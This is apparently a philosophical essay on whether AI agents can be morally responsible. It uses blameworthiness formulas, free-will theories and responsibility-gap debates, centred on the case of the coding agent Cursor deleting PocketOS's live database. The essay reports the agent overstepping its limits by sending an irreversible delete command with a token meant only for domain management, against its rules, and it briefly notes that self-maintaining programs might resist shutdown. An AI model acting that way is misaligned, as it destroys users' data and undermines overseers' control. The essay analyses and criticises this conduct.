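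Suppose a program can delete a storage volume straight away or ask an engineer first. In its causal model, deleting has a 0.60 chance of destroying live data. Asking has a 0.01 chance, because the engineer might approve the deletion by mistake. Asking also costs 1 unit more, since everyone has to wait for an answer, and N is 10. If the program deletes the volume without asking, its degree of blameworthiness for the data loss is

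(0.60 − 0.01) × (10 − 1)/10 = 0.531.

Now suppose the program's model gives deletion only a 0.02 chance of destroying live data and everything else stays the same. The result is

(0.02 − 0.01) × (10 − 1)/10 = 0.009.

The blame is now almost zero. What happened to the data affects neither figure, because the formula uses only what the agent believed before it acted. A program that suspected the volume was live and deleted it anyway would get 0.531 even if the volume held only test files.

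The figure in the second case is low partly because the formula has no term for how bad the outcome is. A one-point increase in the risk of losing a company's database counts the same as a one-point increase in the risk of losing a log file. Ashton makes a related point about reckless behaviour, that a 0.5% chance of breaking a window isn't comparable to a 0.5% chance of killing someone.

Automated systems also repeat the same choice many times. The chance of at least one loss over 100 independent deletions is about 87% if each carries a 2% risk, compared with 63% if each carries a 1% risk. If we judged the program's policy instead of a single command, δ would be about 0.23, which is far from negligible.

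The program's blameworthiness also falls if it relies on other people's safeguards. Suppose it assigns a 0.60 probability to the volume being live and a 0.95 probability to the cloud provider holding any deletion long enough for someone to reverse it. The chance of a permanent loss is then 0.03 if the program deletes the volume and 0.0005 if it asks first, so its blameworthiness falls from 0.531 to about 0.027. The provider's engineers would also have low blameworthiness if they expected customers' programs to ask before deleting anything important.

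Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner notice a similar problem with overfishing. If every fisherman justifiably expects the others to overfish, each can say that his own catch makes little difference, so each gets a low degree of blame. Yet the fishermen as a group could have saved the fish, and the group's degree of blame is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide the group's blame among the fishermen.

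### When ignorance lowers blame

The calculations with 0.60 and 0.02 could describe two programs that send the same command to the same live volume. One recognises that the volume may be live, while the other has a worse model of the company's systems and mistakes the volume for a staging one. Both destroy the data, but the program with the worse model is 59 times less blameworthy. A program with no causal model wouldn't have the probabilities that the formula needs, so it would have no degree of blameworthiness.

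A mistake can raise blame as well as lower it. A program that sent a command it wrongly thought was dangerous would be more blameworthy than one that sent the same command knowing it was safe. But in the cases that do harm, the mistake has usually made an action look safer than it was, so the defect that led to the harm also excuses the program. Ashton also raises the possibility that an algorithm could underestimate the likelihood of a result in a way that protects it from a finding of direct intent.

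We often accept this sort of excuse from people, as when someone flips a switch that sets off an unexpected explosion. But we don't excuse every kind of ignorance, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think a theory of blame shouldn't either. They describe a driver who has had several beers, believes an accident is unlikely, and runs over a pedestrian. They also describe a doctor who prescribes a drug that kills a patient with a heart condition. He thought the drug was safe, but only because he was too lazy to read the warnings. In both cases, they say, we should use the probabilities the person ought to have had. The formula allows this, since it works with any probabilities.

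*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) discusses an English case from 1837 in which a man ignored his neighbour's repeated warnings that his haystack was a fire hazard. The court judged him by what a reasonable person would have done and did not accept his limited intelligence as a defence. Rane argues that erratic behaviour shouldn't excuse "an AI model and its human handlers" either.

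With this repair, a program can't escape blame by being overconfident. In the invented example from the start, 30 of 100 volumes held production data, so a program that hasn't checked a volume might be expected to give it a 0.30 chance of being live, whatever its own model implies. Its blameworthiness for deleting the volume without asking would then be (0.30 − 0.01) × 0.9 = 0.261, instead of 0.009.

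### What an AI system should have known

It is hard to say what an AI system ought to have known. Ashton points out that people judge each other's knowledge fairly well because they have had similar experiences. Algorithms come in many designs, and we can't assume that a given one has any particular piece of knowledge. Ashton discusses a proposal to ask what it would be reasonable to expect of an algorithm given the current state of the technology. Courts would need AI experts to tell them this, and the answer would keep changing, since an ability that was rare in 2021 may be standard in a coding agent now.

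The standard could also depend on what a system is for. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers holding an agent built for a specialised field to a higher standard than a general-purpose agent working in the same field. This seems reasonable, but it might discourage companies from building specialised agents. It would also be awkward to apply to a product like Cursor, which is a specialised tool built around a general-purpose model.

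Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, do apply such a standard to AI systems. They consider systems that make some decisions alone and pass uncertain ones to a person. They hold that the system should always consider that asking a person might help. If it makes a bad decision without asking, they say it shares responsibility with whoever designed the mechanism for passing decisions on, even if the person would have made the same mistake. In that case, asking would not have changed the outcome, so it is hard to see why the system should be responsible for the outcome and not just for failing to ask. But the standard is at least clear, and it requires the system only to ask when it might be wrong, not to know the right answer.

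Whether such a standard can support blame depends on why the agent lacked the knowledge. The drunk driver and the doctor could both have avoided their ignorance, the driver by not drinking and the doctor by reading the warnings. An AI system can sometimes avoid its ignorance too. Suppose a coding agent can list the contents of a volume but deletes it without looking. If tests showed that it usually checks in similar situations, we could fairly say that it should have checked this time, in the sense that it had the ability and didn't use it.

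A warning can also remove ignorance as an excuse. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (2025) uses logic to work out when this happens, and argues that people who hear relevant news must take it into account unless it contradicts something they already know. By that standard, a program that receives a rule against destructive commands can't be excused on the grounds that nothing suggested the command might be dangerous.

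Other gaps in a system's knowledge come from its training. If a network never learned that an access token can give access to things outside the project where it finds the token, it may have no reason to check. It didn't choose its training data and couldn't have asked for better data beforehand. The people who trained it could have used better data or tested for the gap before selling the product. In this case, saying that the system should have known seems to mean only that someone should have built it to know.

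For this reason, several proposals for a "reasonable" AI standard apply to the makers. Despite its name, the "Reasonable Agent Standard" in *Acting with AI* (2026) is a standard of care for developers, who meet it by building in features such as checks on whether an action breaks the user's constraints. *Operational Agency* (2026) uses an AI system's safeguards and training constraints as evidence of whether a "reasonable AI developer" would have built it that way. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) treats negligence as a company's failure to set up ways to find flaws in its systems. Its example is a company with no process that would have revealed that its diagnostic AI had learned mainly from patients in one demographic group.

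Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, reach a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. They think that current AI systems don't have intentions in the way people do, so a law that requires intention might hold no one liable. They recommend objective standards, which don't depend on the system's intentions, but they write in a summary for Oxford's law faculty that "the AI programs themselves are not the responsible actors".

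A standard of conduct for an AI system can be useful even when only its makers can deserve blame. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposed method for investigating failures in groups of AI agents, checks each participant's conduct against both its stated duties and a reasonable-agent standard. It separately records whether any breach caused the harm, and it leaves legal liability to the courts. An investigator could use a standard like this to establish that a coding agent should have checked a volume before deleting it. That finding would not show that the agent deserves blame, since a car's brakes can also fall short of a standard without deserving blame.

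## What moral responsibility needs beyond a causal model

A driver can deserve blame for a crash, but the car's brakes can't. Philosophers usually explain this difference by saying that a responsible agent must control what it does and be aware of certain facts about it. In *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021) take these as the two standard conditions and ask whether anything stops an AI system from meeting them. Other philosophers think an agent also needs thoughts with a meaning of their own, or feelings. If any of these conditions is necessary and a reasoning agent can lack it, premise 3 is false, however good the agent's causal model is.

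### Responding to reasons

Many philosophers think that people can act freely even if everything they do has prior causes. Their most popular account of control draws heavily on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. On that account, an agent controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons. The process must be receptive, meaning that it enables the agent to recognise reasons for and against acting, including moral ones, and reactive, meaning that it can change what the agent does in response. Fischer and Ravizza demand more receptivity than reactivity. The agent has to recognise reasons in a pattern that makes sense, but it is enough that it would act on a good reason in some circumstances. A stricter reactivity requirement would excuse weak-willed people, who see what they should do but don't do it.

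Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller argue that none of these requirements rules out AI systems. People can tell that a swimmer is in trouble from the shouting and waving, which a machine can also detect, so neither needs a special detector for people in need. Conscious deliberation isn't necessary either, since someone who jumps in to help without deliberating is still responding to a reason.

Researchers could test whether a coding agent responds to reasons by changing the reasons it has for and against an action. Suppose an agent encounters the same credential error in 100 runs, and it deletes the storage volume in 7 and asks an engineer in 93. When the researchers add a note that the volume holds live bookings, the agent never deletes it. When they instead add a note that the volume is a spare copy, the agent deletes it in 60 of 100 runs. These results would be good evidence that the agent responds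 to reasons. To test whether it responds to moral reasons, the researchers could add that the bookings belong to another company, so losing them would not harm the user.

A sceptic might say that the agent has only learned which outputs tend to earn rewards. Kasirzadeh and McGeer take this worry seriously in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*. They borrow the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between satisfying a standard and applying one, as a skilled person does when trying to get something right. A game-playing program may improve its strategy without understanding why the new one works better. Kasirzadeh and McGeer leave open whether systems trained by reinforcement learning could come to respond to reasons, but think it plausible that sensitivity to feedback and responsiveness to reasons differ in degree. A system that responded to reasons would be responsible for its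 performance in a basic sense, but it would be morally responsible only if those reasons included moral ones.

A causal model helps with this condition because many reasons concern what an action will cause. But even a perfect model of the consequences could leave out other reasons. For example, PocketOS had created its access token only for managing web domains, which was a reason not to use the token for anything else, even if deleting the volume had been harmless.

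### Free will

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes three conditions for free will. The system must be an intentional agent, which pursues goals based on its beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities to choose from. And it must have causal control, meaning its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

World models serve as evidence for the first condition. A language model trained only to predict text might still form beliefs, since an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. List cites Gurnee and Tegmark's 2023 finding that language models have internal representations of where places are and when things happened.

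The second condition looks harder for a computer to meet, because the exact state of a deterministic program fixes what it does next. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose we describe a coding agent by its beliefs, saying that it has a credential error and is unsure what the volume holds. A vast number of circuit states fit that description, and some may lead to a deletion and others to a question. Both outcomes are therefore possible given the description of the agent's beliefs, even though the exact state allows only one. List holds that this looser kind of possibility is the relevant one for people as well as machines. The weather is open in the same way, though it makes no choices. On List's account, openness amounts to choice only if the best explanation of the system treats it as an agent that chooses.

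A belief or intention causally controls an action only if the agent would not have acted that way without it, and would also have acted that way with it in other similar circumstances. The taxi network experiments come close to testing this directly, because they edited the network's representation of its position and its next turn usually changed to fit. An equivalent experiment on a coding agent would change its representation of a volume from staging to production and test whether it still sent the delete command.

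List argues that the idea of AI systems having free will is much less far-fetched than people might expect, but doesn't claim that any current system has it. A chess computer doesn't qualify, because we can explain it equally well as a machine that follows a fixed rule from one board position to the next. Martela (2025) goes further in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, concluding that agents built from a language model with memory and planning have "functional free will". According to The Debrief, Martela thinks we have to assume that the latest agents have free will if we want to understand and predict them, but examined only two systems, one of which plays Minecraft. Two systems are a small sample for a claim about the latest agents in general.

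Both arguments depend on which explanation of a system is best, which could change as researchers' tools improve. If someone found a simple mechanical explanation of Cursor's behaviour, the case for calling it a chooser would weaken, even though Cursor had not changed. List can accept this because the paper treats a successful explanation in terms of choice as evidence of agency, not as what makes a system an agent.

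Even if a system clearly met all three conditions, that would not establish premise 3. List thinks great apes plausibly have free will in this sense, although they largely lack the capacity for moral thought that responsibility requires. The conditions also don't address where an agent's desires come from. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela says that developers who instruct an AI to behave a certain way pass on their own moral convictions to it.

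### Aims that someone else chose

Sripada argues in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* that no agent with a reinforcement learning design can be truly responsible for what it does. A reward function determines what counts as success for such an agent. Suppose the function gives 10 points for cheese and none for grapes. The agent may get grapes by accident, or because it is wrong about which path leads where. But if it knows where each path leads and makes no errors, it will always go for the cheese. It can't learn to prefer grapes either, because for this agent learning means getting better at obtaining reward. If the function instead rewards something harmful, the agent can't knowingly and competently do good, and Sripada thinks it would be wrong to blame it.

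Several fixes seem not to work. Randomness makes the agent less predictable without giving it other aims. A second reward function that selects the first would itself be fixed. A designer could tell the agent to do whatever morality requires, but another designer could tell a second agent to do whatever its selfish interests require, and that agent might work out a moral principle without any motive to act on it. On this argument, a better causal model makes things worse because it removes the mistakes that might have led the agent to the grapes.

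Sripada accepts that the same conclusion would hold for people if human brains work this way, and treats whether they do as an open empirical question. So the argument is at least as much a challenge to responsibility in general as a way to separate machines from people. An agent with fixed aims may also still have the relevant freedom. List discusses Martin Luther, who allegedly said that he could do no other than stand by his criticism of the Church. In List's view, Luther could have done otherwise, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. The cheese-seeking agent could be said to reject the grapes in the same sense.

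Luther's values had changed over his life, though, whereas the agent's reward function can't change through learning. This may be why we are more willing to blame Luther's opponents for their values, or praise Luther for his, than to blame the cheese-seeker. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller don't require agents to be the full authors of their aims, and point out that people aren't the ultimate source of their own decisions either. They argue that a modest degree of flexibility, which designers don't fully control, is enough. That seems right about whether a system that someone built can be responsible at all, but it leaves open how much flexibility a particular product has.

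### A first-person point of view

Control also requires some awareness. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller list what an agent must be aware of to be responsible for a wrong action: what it is doing, that the action is wrong, the relevant consequences, and at least one permissible alternative. The agent needn't be actively thinking about these things. A driver who gets home while thinking about something else was still using information about the other cars, and could easily have brought it to mind. If responsibility required more awareness than this, we couldn't blame distracted drivers for accidents.

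They see no great difficulty with consequences and alternatives. A causal model contributes most directly here, since it lets an agent compare what different actions would bring about. They suggest that a system could also have a function that labels an action, given its circumstances, as "permissible" or "wrong", for example, and could adjust that function with feedback. Whether producing such labels amounts to understanding right and wrong is a separate problem.

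The remaining requirement is awareness of the action as one's own. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller give the example of Marta, who lives in a pandemic. A new substance makes an infected person's nose change colour. Marta's nose has changed, but a trick of the light hides this from her, and she sets off for the cinema. A neighbour shouts that Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19. If she doesn't realise that she is the Marta being talked about, she now knows that Marta is doing something wrong without knowing that she herself is, and Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think we would not hold her responsible. She lacks a first-person representation, the kind of thought that people express with the word "I".

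An agent seems unable to work out which individual it is from other knowledge alone, however much it has. It is like someone with a perfect map that has no "you are here" sign. In one thought experiment, two robots share a closed environment, where C3PO names events out loud and R2D2 beeps. Both know every impersonal fact about the place, including that R2D2 is the one beeping. It still doesn't follow that either robot knows which of the two it is.

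An agent can have a causal model without representing which actions are its own. The transition probabilities that the 2025 theorem recovers give the likelihood of each outcome of an action, but not who performs the action. The taxi network represents the taxi's position, but there is only one taxi in its world, so it never has to distinguish its own moves from anyone else's.

To predict well with a causal model in a shared environment, an agent needs some way of marking which actions are its own. Suppose agents and engineers work on the same servers and record their actions in one log. As in the earlier example with 100 volumes, the engineers' deletions would rarely lose data, because the engineers check first. An agent that mixed up its own unchecked deletions with theirs could badly underestimate the risk of deleting a volume.

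Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller deny that giving the system a special tag or name is enough, since C3PO could know all about the tag without knowing whose it was. One could reply that it depends on how the tag works. If an agent stops when it learns that a tagged action is doing damage, without first having to work out whose tag it is, then the tag does much of what "I" does for Marta when she finally understands the shout and turns back.

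Whether that would be a first-person representation depends on which theory of such representations is right, and philosophers don't agree on one. Some explain them through conscious experience, which would make the question about AI systems at least as hard as whether they are conscious. Sebastián has instead proposed that they come from the role certain states play in helping a system maintain itself, as living things do. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do that. However, developers have a good reason not to build one, because a program that works to keep itself running may resist being switched off. A few philosophers deny that first-person representation is a special kind of representation. If they are right, this obstacle disappears, and so does what Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller take to be the main source of people's reluctance to hold machines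 responsible.

### Meaning and commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that current language models are the wrong kind of thing to be responsible. The argument applies to transformers, the network design behind most of these models, and has five steps:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Making commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to treat actions as one's own.
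3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems lack both of the abilities in step 2.
5. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something. If you see a dog in a yard and think "there is a dog in the yard", your thought is about the dog and means something to you. If there is no dog, you are mistaken. A thermometer that reads 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake. Keshet calls the thought's intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived. The first step of the argument rests on cases like the difference between deceiving a friend on purpose and causing harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver's behaviour expresses something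 they can answer for.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. Keshet describes a transformer as a mapping from inputs to outputs. It turns the text so far into a probability for each possible next word or word-fragment, then either draws one at random or always takes the most likely one. Random variation between runs is not a choice between options. In Keshet's view, systems that write out several lines of reasoning and pick the best are doing more of the same computation.

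Keshet is right that a random draw isn't a choice, but in the invented test of a coding agent, the draw explains only part of the behavior. It explains why the agent deleted the volume in a particular 7 runs out of 100, but not why the number of deletions fell to 0 when a note mentioned live bookings. Something in the network changed the probabilities in response to a fact that counted against deletion, and that is where we should look for reasons. Anything that reacts to its surroundings, including a brain, can be described as a mapping from inputs to outputs. That description fits both an enormous table of stored answers and a system that works out what will happen, so we can't use it to determine which of them a transformer is.

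The reply to functionalism in the same paper has a similar gap. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of how it relates to a system's inputs, behaviour and other states. Keshet answers that matching a person's input-output behaviour doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. Most functionalists would agree, because their theory also concerns the states between input and output.

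The evidence of world models also bears on the claim that a model trained on text only relates symbols to other symbols. The taxi network learned only from lists of directions, yet it came to use an internal map of Manhattan. Many current theories of representation count this map as a genuine representation. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller rely on Nicholas Shea's theory, under which an internal state represents something if it stands in a useful relation to that thing and the system uses this relation to carry out a task that a process such as learning from feedback has given it. When the network confused one intersection with another, "mistaken" described it better than "malfunctioning", because its next turn made sense given where it had placed the taxi.

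Keshet also describes only part of how developers train these models. Keshet stresses that a model learns to predict existing text and doesn't generate its own outputs during training. But a model does learn from the results of its own outputs in reinforcement learning, which Sripada calls the basis of agency in artificial systems.

A system's states might have a meaning of their own even if its purposes come from people. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, discusses the philosopher Charles Taylor's example of a computer that is calculating a payroll only because people use it for that. If someone used the same program to work out the digits of pi, it would be doing that instead. People and animals, by contrast, have purposes that don't depend on a user. Dai argues that this difference has nothing to do with capability, so it would remain even if AI became more powerful. The taxi network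 seems to be a mixed case. Its map fits Manhattan however people use it, but it heads for a destination because researchers trained it to and told it where to go.

World models therefore weaken the part of step 4 about meaning much more than the part about commitment. Keshet points out that a model may in one conversation produce the claim that people ought to keep promises, and in another a justification for breaking them, without treating either as binding. People are inconsistent too, but someone who notices the conflict can feel bound to resolve it, and others can hold them to what they said earlier. Cursor's reply to Crane included an admission that it had broken its rules, but the admission carries over to the program's next session only if someone stores it and supplies it again. Software that gives an agent a lasting memory could fix that. If an agent kept its stored promises even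 when breaking them would serve its goal better, the case for treating it as responsible would be harder to dismiss.

*Dignity as Answerability* accepts that AI based on world models now matches or exceeds people in the behaviour by which institutions judge qualities such as self-control. But it argues that this AI lacks "normative selfhood", in which a person's norms are bound up with who that person is. An agent can use a causal model to predict what will happen if it breaks a promise, but that ability doesn't make keeping promises part of who the agent is.

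### Moral understanding and feeling

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. It would donate to charity and betray its friends, as people do, but feel no empathy or guilt. Véliz thinks that algorithms already resemble zombies in certain tasks, and that neither can be a moral agent because neither can feel. Roughly, Véliz argues that a moral agent acts for moral reasons, which requires caring about something because one understands its moral significance. In Véliz's view, only a being that can feel is able to care, and only one that has felt pain understands what it means to inflict it.

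Véliz says that when a robot offers to carry a stranger's heavy shopping, the stranger's struggle is an instruction for the robot rather than a reason, because the robot has no desire to help and no idea what aching arms are like. The robot also can't question the goal someone gave it. We can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only programme it differently.

This last point is out of date, since GPT-4 changed its advice about aspirin when told that an ambulance was on its way, without being reprogrammed. But language models also change their answers because of irrelevant hints, so their openness to persuasion doesn't by itself show that they recognise good reasons.

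In reply, Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that none of the abilities moral agency requires depends on experience. These abilities are action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country without the belief feeling like anything, and can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any particular feeling of wanting. Intentions have more to do with planning than with sensation. Concepts such as equality and democracy don't obviously depend on feelings either.

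Semler thinks that having moral concepts takes more than using moral words correctly. Having a concept probably requires being able to recombine it freely, so that anyone who can think "dogs are cute" and "cats are scary" can also think "cats are cute". Having moral concepts plausibly also requires being able to tell moral rules from conventions. Researchers could test whether a coding agent can make this distinction. The agent should drop the team's rule about file names if a manager says it no longer applies, but it should still object if the manager says it is now fine to wipe another company's records.

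Pain is a harder concept for Semler's side, because part of what we know about pain is how it feels. But some people are born unable to feel physical pain, and we would still blame one of them for breaking somebody's arm. This suggests that an agent can be responsible for causing a harm it has never felt. It doesn't show that a being with no feelings at all could understand cruelty, because these people know other kinds of suffering. In the PocketOS case, the harm was mostly lost work and customers stranded without their cars. A causal model can help an agent see why that was bad by tracing the effects from the deleted volume to the people at the rental desk, but it doesn't give the agent any concern for them.

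People with psychopathy typically feel little empathy or guilt, though many can predict how their actions will affect others and can say which actions people consider wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether they are fully blameworthy. If they aren't, then foresight and knowledge of the rules are not enough for responsibility, and a system with an excellent causal model could fall short in the same way. If they are, then empathy and guilt aren't necessary. That would remove one objection to holding AI systems responsible, but it wouldn't show that they can be, because a person with psychopathy still has experiences and a life that matters to them. Someone who holds Véliz's view could say that people with psychopathy can be blamed because they have these.

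In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued for a much more permissive view, a "mind-less morality" in which something can be a moral agent without free will or mental states. One of their criteria is that the system can change its state without direct outside prompting, and Véliz objects that tornadoes can do this too. A more serious limitation for premise 3 is that, as List reports, the agents they describe needn't have responsibility either. Calling Cursor a moral agent in this sense would mean that we can evaluate what it did as good or bad, which few people would dispute, but not that it deserves blame.

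### What blame and punishment could achieve

P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment* starts from how people hold each other responsible. They feel resentment, gratitude or indignation, depending on the goodwill or ill will they see in an action. These reactions belong to relationships in which people expect some regard from each other. Towards a very young child or someone severely deranged, we usually suspend them and take what Strawson called the objective attitude, which means managing or treating the person instead of resenting them. If an AI system can't take part in such relationships, the objective attitude towards it is the right one.

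A causal model may be necessary for ill will, because an agent shows contempt for a victim only if it has some idea that its action will hurt them. But it isn't enough, because a system could foresee the harm and have no attitude to the victim. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller consider the objection that AI systems' actions can't express moral meaning. They answer that philosophers usually explain moral meaning by analogy with conversation, and that GPT-3 could already hold a conversation. Their answer seems too quick. Although Cursor's apology was fluent, Crane showed no sign of accepting it as one person accepts an apology from another, and he directed his anger at the companies.

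Whether blaming a machine has any point depends on what blame is for. On one view, a wrongdoer ought to suffer, or at least feel pain at having caused harm. Kasirzadeh and McGeer think that if this is right, the AI systems they discuss are unlikely to be suitable targets. But they suggest that perhaps we care about the suffering because we see wrongdoers as lacking concern for others and hope to correct this by making the wrong painful to them. If a system could learn the lesson without the pain, the pain would serve no useful purpose. They doubt that this would satisfy everyone, and it probably wouldn't satisfy victims who want someone to feel remorse. If a system could suffer, building it partly to have something to punish would create a new victim.

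Punishment can also deter, but a causal model is essential for this because a threat influences only an agent that can predict that the penalty will follow from the action. The agent must also want to avoid the penalty, which for an AI system depends largely on its training. A developer who can train a system to avoid penalties for deleting customers' data could usually train it not to delete the data. The threat would be useful mainly where the developer couldn't specify the harm in advance but could rely on someone else to recognise it afterwards.

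Dai doubts that any penalty could hold a language model responsible. Improving the model might count in a trivial sense, but someone has to decide what better behaviour would be, and a model that no one could improve further might still do harm. It is also unclear what the penalty would apply to, since thousands of copies of the same network may be running at once, and retraining changes copies that did nothing wrong.

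Kasirzadeh and McGeer are more hopeful about blame as corrective feedback, which teaches an agent to notice moral considerations it missed. Something like this already happens when a user tells a coding agent what it did wrong and it behaves better for the rest of the session. But the user's complaint usually doesn't change the network. For the lesson to last, someone has to either store it where the agent will read it again or train the model on it, and normally only the developer can train a commercial model.

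## Whether an AI system's agency reduces its developers' responsibility

Premise 4 is that a system's responsibility reduces that of its developers. Some philosophers think developers are less responsible even when the system isn't a moral agent, because a machine that learns and acts by itself leaves them without the control and foresight that blame requires. So the premise has to be tested both for systems that are moral agents and for those that are agents only in the thin sense.

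### Machines that learn

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) gave this argument its best-known form. Its premise is that people are responsible only for what they control. An ordinary machine's manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. The person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Society then bears the loss.

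Learning machines upset this division. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will approach optimal performance in the long run, but it couldn't have predicted this wait. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so its maker has to permit them. Nobody can read what its neural network has learned, and it may work too fast for anyone to supervise. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which isn't realistic, or face a responsibility gap.

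Matthias requires too much foresight for responsibility. A driver who speeds past a school can't predict which child will run into the road, but is still responsible for hitting one. Foreseeing the kind of harm is enough. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge, such as knowing that 97% of lifts perform close to their best, because it doesn't guarantee that a lift won't make errors. But if a manufacturer knows that a few lifts in every hundred will strand people, and could have fitted an override button, being unable to predict which lifts will fail doesn't excuse it. Matthias comes close to accepting this in a footnote, which allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without advertising their dangers.

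The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use, and most commercial language models don't. The files and messages that Cursor encountered at PocketOS were new, but the network's developers had been able to test it.

### Weapons and the wish to punish

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose such a weapon kills soldiers who are surrendering. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, the commander couldn't control its choice, and punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thought it would be wrong to use these weapons because a just war requires someone to bear responsibility for the deaths. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* mentions the reply that such cases may be accidents. That reply works if the weapon failed unpredictably despite careful testing, but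 not if commanders chose to send it out knowing that they couldn't predict whom it would kill.

John Danaher's "retribution gap" (2016), as Lima and Cha describe it, is the problem of who could be a proper subject of retributive blame if AI systems, users and developers might all fail to qualify. People who have been harmed often want someone punished, and if nobody deserves punishment, they may pick a scapegoat. This is a reason to worry about how the public will react to accidents, but it gives little support to premise 4, because a developer who doesn't deserve punishment may still owe the victims an explanation and compensation.

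### Whether there is a gap

Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. According to *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, he thinks there is no gap once we have clarified the concepts. He sees holding others responsible as a flexible practice that people can extend to new technology. Peter Königs asks those who believe in responsibility gaps to say when the gaps arise and why they would be bad. This is hard to do for blame. A developer that took reasonable care deserves no blame, as with any other accident. If it didn't take reasonable care, it is to blame and there is no gap.

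Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci instead divide the gap into four, as *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports in part. The culpability gap is the absence of anyone to blame. The moral accountability gap arises when people can't understand or explain what a system did, and the public accountability gap arises when officials can't explain it to citizens. The active responsibility gap arises when people who build or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm. These gaps need different remedies. A tool that showed why Cursor sent its command might help Anysphere explain the deletion to PocketOS, but it wouldn't make anyone more blameworthy. Training engineers in their duties could prevent another deletion, though it wouldn't explain why this one happened.

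In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that AI leaves us with an abundance of responsible people. The claim is about answerability, which can include a duty to explain oneself to the people one has harmed. On this account, someone is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. Kiener uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to tell the parents that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him.

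Kiener then describes a self-driving car whose software, written by Carol, sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes, though neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan are both answerable, along with any testers, designers and regulators who contributed. By the same reasoning, Anthropic, Anysphere, Railway and PocketOS would probably all have to answer for the deleted database, whether or not Cursor did too.

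Kiener shows that someone nearly always has to answer to the victims. This is valuable, but it leaves part of the problem unsolved, because there may still be no one to blame. Matthias counts someone as responsible if they should be able to explain what they did or if others can fittingly resent them for it. An engineer who can truthfully say "I did my best" has given an explanation but isn't a fitting target for resentment.

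### Commitments and control

People might also close a responsibility gap by volunteering to take responsibility. Kiener (2025) suggests that doing so could be a normative power, an ability to change what we owe others by declaring it, as we do when we promise. Lima and Cha mention that Volvo promised to accept full liability for its self-driving cars. A company can bind itself in this way to pay or to explain what happened, but it can't make itself deserve blame, just as offering to take the blame for a theft doesn't make someone guilty of it. Voluntary commitments also leave victims dependent on a company's goodwill, unless customers or governments insist on the commitment before the system is used.

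Another approach is to design systems that always stay under human control. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* presents responsibility gaps as part of the background to this idea. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it. The tracing condition requires the system's behaviour to be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and their own responsibility for it.

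Neither condition requires constant human monitoring, which would have done little to prevent a deletion that took nine seconds. Cursor failed the tracking condition because it ran the command despite PocketOS's interest in keeping its data and the token's limited purpose. A better causal model might have helped Cursor respond to those reasons. Greater agency can therefore go with greater human control, whereas Matthias describes control as passing from the designer to the machine.

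### Many hands

Other authors attribute the problem to organisations. When a company causes harm, so many people may have contributed that it is hard to single out anyone as responsible. Business ethicists call this the problem of many hands. Mihaela Constantinescu and Muel Kaptein's 2025 article on language models in organisations describes many agents and many interactions at many levels. Krook (2026) cites the article in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* and adds that a single AI agent already combines instructions from its developer and its user with material from other programs. Llorca Albareda argues in *Uncovering the Gap* that the AI gap reduces to the problem of many hands unless we accept that groups can be responsible as groups.

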